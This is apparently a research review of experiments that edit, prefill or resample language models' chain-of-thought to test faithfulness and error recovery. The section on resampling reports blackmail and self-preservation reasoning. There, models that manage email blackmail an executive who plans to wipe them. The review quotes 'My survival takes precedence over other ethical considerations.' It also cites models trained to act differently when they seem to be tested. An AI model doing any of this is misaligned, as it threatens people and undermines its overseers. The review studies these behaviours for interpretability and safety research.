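Researchers first edited models' reasoning to learn whether people could trust it as an explanation of the models' answers. The same experiments also test whether models recover from mistakes, but a good result on one question can be a bad result on the other. A model that reaches the right answer despite an error in its reasoning has recovered, but this may be because its answer depended little on the written reasoning.

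### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. They could not observe that process, so they instead tested whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer.

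In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short and asked for the answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to introduce a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24 percent of 30 percent, or 7.2 percent. When the rewritten sentence changed the 24 to 20, the original model calculated 6 percent. Since 6 percent wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67 percent.

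If the answer stays the same despite the inserted error, Lanham and colleagues infer that the model had probably settled on it before it finished writing its reasoning. They call this post-hoc reasoning and see no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, so the reasoning was not post-hoc, but it could still be unfaithful in other ways.

The table shows results for four of the eight sets. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over different places in the reasoning.

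| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Change when reasoning is cut short | Change when a mistake is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answer depended most on its reasoning in the tasks where it did worst without reasoning. Some of the changes in the last column may be due to chance, because the model sampled a new continuation after each inserted mistake.

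Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and as the problems became easier. This is probably because a capable model can often answer an easy question without written steps. If its answer doesn't depend on those steps, the model would still answer correctly after an error is inserted, and the steps would explain little about how it reached the answer.

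### Three responses to one wrong number

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, illustrate the possible responses with a problem about apples. The model's reasoning says that someone with five apples buys three more, so the total is 5 + 3 = 8. The researchers change the step to say that she buys seven more, so the total is 5 + 7 = 12, and delete everything after it. The model can then continue in one of three ways:

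- It bypasses the error and writes that she has 8 apples, without mentioning the 7.
- It corrects the error openly, noting that the problem says 3, not 7.
- It carries the error forward and writes that she has 12 apples.

The new equation is arithmetically correct, so a model has to compare the step with the question to catch the error.

As with the inserted 54, the first two continuations can't be told apart by their final answer, because both end in 8. Lanham and colleagues' test would treat both as signs that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. That conclusion is reasonable for the bypass, where the model reached 8 without using the edited step, but wrong for the open correction, where the model read the step, rejected it and worked from the corrected number. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that judging reasoning by changes in the final answer overlooks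 how the steps depend on each other.

It can be hard to tell from the continuation whether a model corrected an inserted error or bypassed it. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the continuations. When they tried four versions of its instructions on the continuations that had not carried the error forward, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. The difficult cases are those in which the model uses the correct value without comment. In one, the edited step evaluated "not true" as true, and the model then calculated with the correct value. Under the main instructions, such cases counted as corrections, on the grounds that the model had overridden the error, but two human annotators counted them as bypasses.

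The annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed with each other on 97.4 percent of them, but their consensus matched the main labels on only 76.0 percent. The instructions that gave the figure of 89.2 percent matched the annotators best, so open correction is probably rarer than the main results suggest. On the simpler question of whether the model carried the error forward, the consensus and the main labels matched 96.2 percent of the time.

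A wrong final answer can also be misleading, because the model may have made a different error from the one inserted. In one example, *Fragile Thoughts* followed a correct solution with the remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. This remark caused Ministral 8B to reinterpret the whole problem and answer 60 instead of 45, although the model didn't adopt the false equation.

### Harder questions, more errors carried forward

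Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning. They then edited one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B under the main instructions.

| Questions | Accuracy before filtering | Bypassed | Corrected openly | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
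| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model carried an error forward more often on sets of questions where it was less accurate. The written steps had little influence on its answers to easy questions, but on hard ones it often followed them even when they were wrong.

The comparison between the three sets is flawed because the errors in GSM8K were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were false statements. Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, since they share one format and the same kinds of error. Gemma carried forward 7.5 percent of errors on high-school psychology, where it was 93 percent accurate, and 52.2 percent on college mathematics, where it was 36 percent accurate. The college mathematics figure comes from only 90 continuations.

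The exact figure for BIG-Bench Hard is doubtful because automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, especially when the answer was a word or a letter. In a small random sample, the annotators found that the model had carried the error forward in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent according to the main labels. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 percent and zero, so the order of the three sets stayed the same.

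Jia and Mu also conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error, but their other results suggest that this is too strong. In their regression, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and error type for 0.8 percent. Yet on a set of multistep arithmetic problems, Gemma carried forward 64.5 percent of numerical errors but only 18.6 percent of false statements. Jia and Mu classed these problems as the hardest level in the regression but included only numerical errors there, so the regression could not separate the effects of difficulty and error type at that level.

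The size of a numerical error had little effect on how often the model carried it forward. On the arithmetic problems, the model did so 68.1 percent of the time when the wrong number was off by one, and 66.4 percent when it was twice the correct one. Whether the model carries an error forward seems to depend instead on whether the rest of the solution uses the number.

### Which errors do the most damage

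*Fragile Thoughts* compares five changes to partial solutions of grade-school mathematics problems, using 13 models and 100 problems for each change. Only two introduce a false equation. One is an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and the other is attributed to the problem's author, like the one above. A third change gives a correct value in a different unit, such as seconds where the solution had used minutes. The fourth removes steps, and the fifth adds irrelevant remarks. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

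| Change to the partial solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | −18.0 | −58 | −7 |
| Different unit | −8.6 | −33 | −8 |
| False equation attributed to the author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 |

An arithmetic error did much more damage than a false equation attributed to someone else. The false equation was presented as an opinion and the correct one was still there, so a model could continue the solution without using the false one.

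Larger models were more robust mainly to arithmetic errors. The paper measures robustness as accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it. With every tenfold increase in parameters, this ratio rose by about 0.19 for arithmetic errors, 0.07 for errors in units, and almost nothing for irrelevant remarks. The exact slopes are uncertain because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models, but the main pattern is clear without those guesses. Arithmetic errors lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 56 points but didn't lower the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

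The unit results are harder to interpret because many questions don't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may be correct even if the reference answer is in minutes. This could be one reason large models still lost several points.

The partial solutions containing the errors may also have been in the user's message rather than the model's own turn. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution had a typo", and Mistral Large began by offering to review the partial solution, which is how a model would respond to work that a user had submitted. If the partial solutions were in the user's message, the results may overstate how well the same models would recover from an error in their own turn.

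### Recognising a bad thought without leaving it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted whole stretches of text at the start of a model's reasoning. Their main models were five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of thought:

- Uninformative thoughts ramble without saying anything about the problem.
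- Irrelevant thoughts solve a completely different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the question, for example by finding the value of a polynomial at 6 instead of 8.
- Incorrect thoughts address the right question but reach a wrong answer.

The researchers first showed each model a question with a thought and asked whether the thought was helpful. The large models were almost perfect at rejecting irrelevant thoughts. All the models did badly at identifying incorrect ones, which they could catch only by checking the solution or solving the problem themselves.

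Then the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning and left the reasoning block open. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, and in the worst case one model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most harmful, even though the models had identified them easily when asked.

The two tasks differ in their instructions as well as in where the thought appears. The instructions for the first task described what to look for, such as whether the thought solved a different question, while those for the second didn't mention that anything might be wrong. The results therefore show that a model that can recognise a bad thought may not do so unprompted. A general instruction to look for mistakes didn't close the gap, since it changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points.

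Larger models did worse with short irrelevant thoughts, which contained only the first tenth of the reasoning about another question. The smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families also did not improve with size. Yang, Lee and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to continue the inserted thought. This is consistent with models making inferences about the speaker, because a model that predicts text better would also be better at continuing the wrong document.

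The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In another nine, it returned to the right question only in the answer, and in the remaining five it was correct by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the irrelevant topic. The model rechecked its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked a step within the wrong problem rather than whether it was solving the right one.

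### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models respond differently to an error in the user's message than to the same error at the start of their own reply. Asked for the sum of 1 and 1, one model corrected the user's claim that the answer is 3, but when the same claim was at the start of its own reply, it ended the reply there.

Tsui's measure of the difference, the self-correction blind spot, is

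blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error appears in the model's own turn instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the correct answer 80 percent of the time when the error is the user's and 20 percent when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2 / 0.8, or 75 percent. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning was 64.5 percent. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions, mistakes inserted into grade-school mathematics, and real mistakes from other models' solutions. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, since the models often corrected the same errors in the user's message.

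It is less certain that the model treats the error differently because the error seems to be its own. An error in the user's message comes before a marker that opens a new assistant turn, so the model starts a new response. When "The answer is 3." is in the model's own turn, the answer is already finished and the model may have nothing left to write. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the turn. The earlier evidence that a new turn marker can restore refusal suggests that the marker alone could have a large effect.

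Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With this addition, models without reasoning did about as well as the corresponding reasoning models.

| Model without reasoning | Accuracy with the error in its turn | After adding "Wait" | Corresponding reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
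| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

"Wait" is also a forced token. In ordinary text, a correction often follows it, so a model that corrects itself after "Wait" is continuing from inserted text as it would from any other. The model must still be able to find the correct answer, as these models evidently could. But the result doesn't show that they would have started to correct the error without the added word.

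The training data may explain why they don't. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in sets of training examples. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the medians in two sets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of the latter kind, most of them not mathematical, reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. The effect was larger than in the small study of training on flawed mathematical reasoning, but the two studies used different models and measures.

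Tsui used the method that produced the refusal direction to find a direction in the models' activations that represents whose turn it is. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own turn. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

The 64.5 percent figure applies to inserted errors. Moving an error to the user's message helps much less when the model made the error itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or failed to use it.

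### Why the results differ

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, seem to contradict Yang, Lee and colleagues. They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that recovery was nearly perfect in most cases. Larger models generally recovered better. Their seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

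The experiments differ mainly in how much of the model's own reasoning they kept. Yang, Lee and colleagues began the reasoning block with the unhelpful thought, so all the reasoning the model had to continue from was misleading. von Recum and colleagues kept the model's correct reasoning up to a chosen point and, for most kinds of edit, changed only the last step. In the second setup, a model that infers what it is writing from the text so far would have much more evidence for the original problem than for the interruption.

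The questions also differed in difficulty. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could solve, including the smallest. These must have been easy for the larger models, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that models carry few errors forward on easy questions. This may also partly explain why larger models recovered better. The main measure in von Recum and colleagues' study counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were correct, so it could fail three times without lowering its score.

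Early edits did more damage than late ones in both studies that varied position, one by von Recum and colleagues and the other by Jia and Mu. In Jia and Mu's study, models carried forward 33.5 percent of early errors, 27.4 percent of those in the middle and 22.5 percent of late ones. These results can't show how quickly a model recovers, because an edit's position affects more than the number of steps left for recovery. A late edit leaves fewer steps, which should make late errors worse if models recover at a constant rate per step. But it also leaves more correct reasoning in place, sometimes including the answer, and fewer later steps depend on the edited one.

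*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes a design that could separate some of these influences. It keeps some of the model's own reasoning, then inserts some of the same model's reasoning about a different question, and researchers can vary the two lengths independently. Because the inserted text has the model's usual style, the design also partly avoids the objection that handwritten edits don't resemble what the model would write.

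To recover from an inserted error, a model needs room to keep reasoning before it answers, and not every experiment provides it. When Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted a complete irrelevant thought, it ended with a final answer, so the natural next step was to stop reasoning. Tsui's simplest errors were also complete answers. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the solutions with missing steps broke off at "Therefore, the answer is:", which encourages an immediate guess. In one example, Ministral 3B guessed wrongly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps before answering. A model that normally works through problems can keep reasoning even when the inserted text leaves no room for it.

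This is probably the main reason newer reasoning models do better. Tsui found they had little or no blind spot and sometimes corrected errors in their own turn slightly more often than those in the user's message. In Jia and Mu's study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill carried forward 16.8 percent of errors on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 65.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the researchers edited the steps the DeepSeek model wrote after its reasoning block. If the original reasoning remained in its context, the model could have taken the correct answer from there.

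Expressions of doubt seem important to recovery in reasoning models, but they are not enough. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, phrases such as "let me check" became rarer and accuracy fell. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference, perhaps because their older model wrote only about four sentences of reasoning and expressed little doubt in them. Inserting random characters or unrelated text triggered expressions of doubt and helped the models recover, but could make the reasoning more than three times as long.

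Yang, Lee and colleagues tested a similar cue, adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and full misdirecting ones, but only to about half its normal level at most. Tsui's "Wait" worked much better, probably because the error was usually in the sentence or step just before it, so the model could find it by checking only that part. After a long irrelevant thought, the model has to doubt the whole line of reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model's failures show that it can reconsider many steps without questioning the overall approach.

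## Experiments that resample a model's reasoning

An inserted sentence may have no effect on a model's decision because it is irrelevant or because the model rejected it as out of place. Resampling largely avoids this ambiguity because the model writes the alternatives itself.

### Measuring what a sentence changes

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of each sentence in a chain of thought as follows:

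1. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence and had the model generate 100 continuations, each with a new sentence in its place.
2. They set aside the continuations in which the new sentence meant roughly the same as the original.
3. They generated another 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

If S is the original sentence, T the new one and A the final answer, then

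importance(S) = D[ P(A | T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ P(A | S) ]

where D is the KL divergence, the measure that Qi and colleagues used to compare safety-trained models with base models.

Suppose that a model has to decide whether to send a threat, and that it does so in 80 of the 100 continuations that keep a certain sentence. When it writes a new sentence instead, 60 of the 100 say much the same as the original, and 48 of these lead to a threat. The other 40 say something different, and 20 of these lead to a threat. The formula therefore compares a rate of 50 percent with one of 80 percent:

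0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

Without the second step, the new rate would be 68 percent and the importance only 0.04, because most of the new sentences repeat the old one. The result has no sign, so 0.22 alone doesn't show whether the sentence encouraged or discouraged the threat.

Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable when few of the new sentences, for example fewer than ten, differ from the original. With two equally likely outcomes, comparing 10 continuations with 100 gives an average divergence of about 0.05 even if the sentence has no effect.

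### Plans and doubts in mathematics

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time and analysed one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

"Thought Anchors" first interrupted the model's reasoning and demanded an answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But an earlier decision may make a calculation inevitable, and this method misses the decision's influence if it interrupts the model before the resulting work is done. Resampling lets the model finish. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step influenced the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did.

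In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It initially headed toward 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. The thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this change.

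Here the model recovered from its own mistake, which experiments with inserted errors can only imitate. But expressing doubt doesn't always lead to recovery. In another problem, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference". This sentence made it 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again later, but its final answer was still wrong.

The filter for meaning may understate the importance of calculations. A separate model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences counted as different if the cosine similarity of their lists was below 0.8. This threshold was the median in the data, so half of all pairs counted as different. Such models mostly respond to topic and wording, and might treat "the total is 187" and "the total is 178" as the same sentence. The filter would then remove continuations in which a different calculation changed the answer.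 Consistent with this, Bogdan and colleagues found that new versions of calculations seldom counted as different. They found the same ranking of sentence types in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they analysed it with the same method.

The researchers also used attention as a more independent test. Some of the model's attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, most often plans, doubts and checks. The researchers then blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones.

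### Why handwritten sentences have so little effect

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test the editing experiments themselves. They adapted their main scenario from earlier research on AI agents that turn against their employers. In it, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical question or suggested a pause.

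The off-policy sentences, which came from the researchers, other models, and the same model's reasoning in a different context, had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences, which the researchers selected from the model's own samples at the same point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A scenario about whistleblowing gave similar results, as did insertions at random points.

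In their conference slides, the researchers suggest that a model may ignore text because it seems to come from someone else or because it seems irrelevant. The results point more towards irrelevance, since sentences the same model wrote in another context should match its style, yet they did no better than handwritten ones. Using the model's token probabilities to help choose the wording was not enough either.

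Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ignored the sentence and the percentage in which it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
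|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences led to a new plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others, a much smaller gap than the one in final decisions. So handwritten sentences usually changed what the model wrote next but rarely affected the outcome. The model may have returned to blackmail later, which would count as recovery even though it is undesirable.

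A new plan may also be no better than the old one. In one example, the model was considering the passcode that the executive needed to start the wipe. After the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?", it moved on to using the affair to have the executive removed.

In mathematics, the pattern partly reversed: resampled sentences were the most likely to have no immediate effect, and handwritten ones the least likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, handwritten errors are a fairer test in mathematics than handwritten moral doubts are in a decision about blackmail. The objection to off-policy text would then be weaker for most of the experiments with inserted errors.

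Who wrote the sentences may not fully explain why resampled ones have a larger effect than handwritten ones. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds directly to the idea before it, whereas the borrowed "But I'm not sure" could appear anywhere. The insertion point may also matter, because a model that readily produces an ethical objection at some point may already be close to changing course there. The comparison is therefore fair only if the handwritten sentences go in at exactly the points where suitable samples exist.

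### Ideas that return after removal

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of times an idea returns after resampling. They resampled from just before the sentence and searched the new continuation for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match was similar enough, they cut the reasoning there and resampled again. For example, a plan to threaten someone might disappear from sentence 20 after the first resampling but return in sentence 26. If it returns in sentence 31 after the second resampling and doesn't return after the third, its resilience is 2.

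They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never appeared. Plans stood out under this stricter formula, whereas all types of sentence had looked about equally important under the ordinary one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Inserting such statements made almost no difference, whether handwritten or resampled.

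Macar and colleagues interpret these statements as after-the-fact rationalizations. They call the result a null finding and don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part.

That caution is justified because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, which also tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. Removing a sentence about survival from the reasoning changes neither of these. A model could also act on a motive without stating it. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, demonstrated this with two coding models trained to add type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program handles, more often when a task looked like a test. After resampling removed every detected mention of being tested from the reasoning, one model still added type hints 7.0 percentage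 points more often in apparent tests, and the other 65.3 points more often.

An idea can also seem unimportant because something else would have led to the same result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering single steps revealed little about their roles, because the model could recover the correct answer from other steps. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, where they changed prompts instead of reasoning. Their model was asked to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35 percent, and removing several possible motives together lowered it to about 3 percent. Changing the country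 to Sweden had no effect while the other motives remained, but had a clear effect once they were removed.

Singh and colleagues consider such prompt changes by far their most effective test of a model's motives. A prompt change can remove the circumstances that give rise to a motive, whereas resampling removes only the motive's expression in the reasoning. They acknowledge, however, that it can be hard to know exactly what a prompt change alters.

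The finding that plans have high importance has a different weakness. The stricter formula selects continuations by what the model writes after the original cut, which can show an effect where there is none. Suppose replacing a plan makes no difference, so 80 of 100 continuations still end in blackmail. The plan reappears in 72 of these 80, because a model usually plans blackmail before attempting it, but in only 2 of the other 20. Keeping only the continuations without the plan leaves 8 that end in blackmail and 18 that don't, a rate of 31 percent. The drop from 80 to 31 percent makes the plan seem very important, although it comes entirely from the selection.

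Resampling from each point where the idea returns, instead of discarding those continuations, should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The finding about plans may therefore partly reflect how closely a plan resembles the action it leads to. The finding about self-preservation is less affected by this problem, since this kind of selection usually exaggerates a link rather than hiding one.

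### Continuing from reasoning written under a hint

The transplant test is closer to a prefill, because the model continues from reasoning it would be less likely to write under its current prompt. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

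They then removed the hint from the question, inserted the first sentence of this reasoning and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The more of the reasoning they inserted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model did not correct the inserted reasoning, even though the question no longer contained the hint.

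Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall, and that the model reasons sincerely from a biased selection instead of inventing a case for an answer it has already chosen. The gradual rise doesn't rule out an invented case, because a model that had already chosen its answer could also build its case one sentence at a time, and this would persuade a reader who hadn't seen the hint just as gradually.

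Some rise would also be expected without a hint, because the researchers selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning normally makes its final answer more likely as it proceeds. The full set of responses provides better evidence of the hint's influence. Across those responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint. This word often precedes a correction, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider.

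*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a replication on a personal website, inserted the 14-billion-parameter model's misled reasoning into two smaller models. As a control, it also inserted reasoning in which the larger model had reached the correct answer without a hint. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that the reasoning supported, before and after the whole chain of thought was inserted.

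| Model that continued | Hinted answer, before | Hinted answer, after | Correct answer, before | Correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B (original study) | 30.3% | 99.3% | – | – |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% | 92.5% | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% | 77.1% | 36.4% | 84.1% |

Correct reasoning influenced the small models about as strongly as misled reasoning did. The test therefore shows a general tendency to commit to a line of reasoning rather than a particular weakness for biased arguments. The figures for whole chains of thought are the least informative on this point, because by the end of a chain the answer is usually nearly explicit.

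Qwen3-1.7B sometimes resisted the inserted reasoning. Its resistance depended on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer the model already tended to choose, and apparently not on whether it detected the bias. On seven of 35 questions, it followed the correct reasoning and mostly rejected the misled reasoning. Without help, it had chosen the correct answer to these questions 49 percent of the time and the hinted answer only 1 percent of the time. On six other questions, it followed the misled reasoning and mostly rejected the correct reasoning. It had rarely chosen the correct answer to these questions without help. These results agree with the earlier prediction that commitment should be stronger where a model is uncertain.

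The samples are small, and the original model was easy to mislead on these questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from the same teacher and may share the original model's weaknesses, so its strong response may not be typical. The replication also found that the 47 entries in the source data contained only 38 distinct questions.

### Cost and the choice of responses

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The responses that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged about 4,200 tokens. If a continuation is on average half as long as a full response, generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences in a single response takes about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analysing a response afterwards than to monitoring a model while it works.

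The computation required limits how many responses researchers can study. The blackmail experiments began with only 20 responses per model, all of which ended in blackmail. The experiments show what sustained the decision in those responses, but such responses would seldom contain a sentence that usually prevents blackmail. The mathematics results also come from selected cases, in this case problems that the model solved only some of the time. Resampling needs this variation because it cannot detect a sentence's effect on the answer if every continuation reaches the same one.

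*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for the computation it requires and for how much it measures at once. Because the model rewrites everything after the cut, the result combines a sentence's direct effect with the effects of everything it leads to. This makes it harder to trace which steps depend on which, but it is useful for studying recovery because the result includes any later correction.

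One way to reduce the computation is to spread the continuations over many responses. In a study of hiring, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a computing job. They collected 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, generated only one continuation from each sentence and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. On one résumé, remarking that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. These averages measure the usual effect of a type of sentence and can't show its effect in a single response.

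## Whether models defend answers they did not choose

People might say a model "doubles down" on a forced answer, such as 54 for 17 × 3, if it continues from the answer, invents a reason for it, or keeps it after a user objects. These behaviours need separate tests because a model can show one without the others. It might build on the 54 but drop it at the first objection, or keep it without ever giving a reason. None of these behaviours alone shows that the model favours the answer because it treats the answer as its own. Researchers test for that by changing who appears to have given the answer and checking whether the model treats it differently.

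### False reasons for early answers

The best-known evidence of invented reasons comes from answers the models chose themselves. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Most questions take several steps to work out, but both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first word more than 95 percent of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6 percent.

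The models always gave a reason after a wrong answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason, but that product is 9685. When asked separately, it answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In new sessions, GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own. The researchers call this pattern hallucination snowballing.

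They suggest that the model commits to an answer with its first word, before it can work through the necessary steps, and then keeps the rest of the reply consistent with that answer. The first word therefore acts much like a forced token, even though the model sampled it. When the prompt asked the models to think step by step first, they made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10 percent on the prime questions and 30 percent on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning nearly always contained a claim of the same kind, which now followed from an early mistake instead of the first word.

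These results are from 2023 models, and reasoning models now work through such questions before they answer. The recognition test was also lenient, because every number in the first set was prime. The right reply to "Is it divisible by 13?" was therefore always "no", and a model that tended to say "no" would have done well.

A model that rejects a claim in a new session may still register it as true while writing it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers from each model, such as "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, and kept those that the same model contradicted when asked separate factual questions. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the model's turn and let the model continue. The models took back between 11 and 26 percent of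 the wrong answers in one set of questions and between 1.5 and 15 percent in the other.

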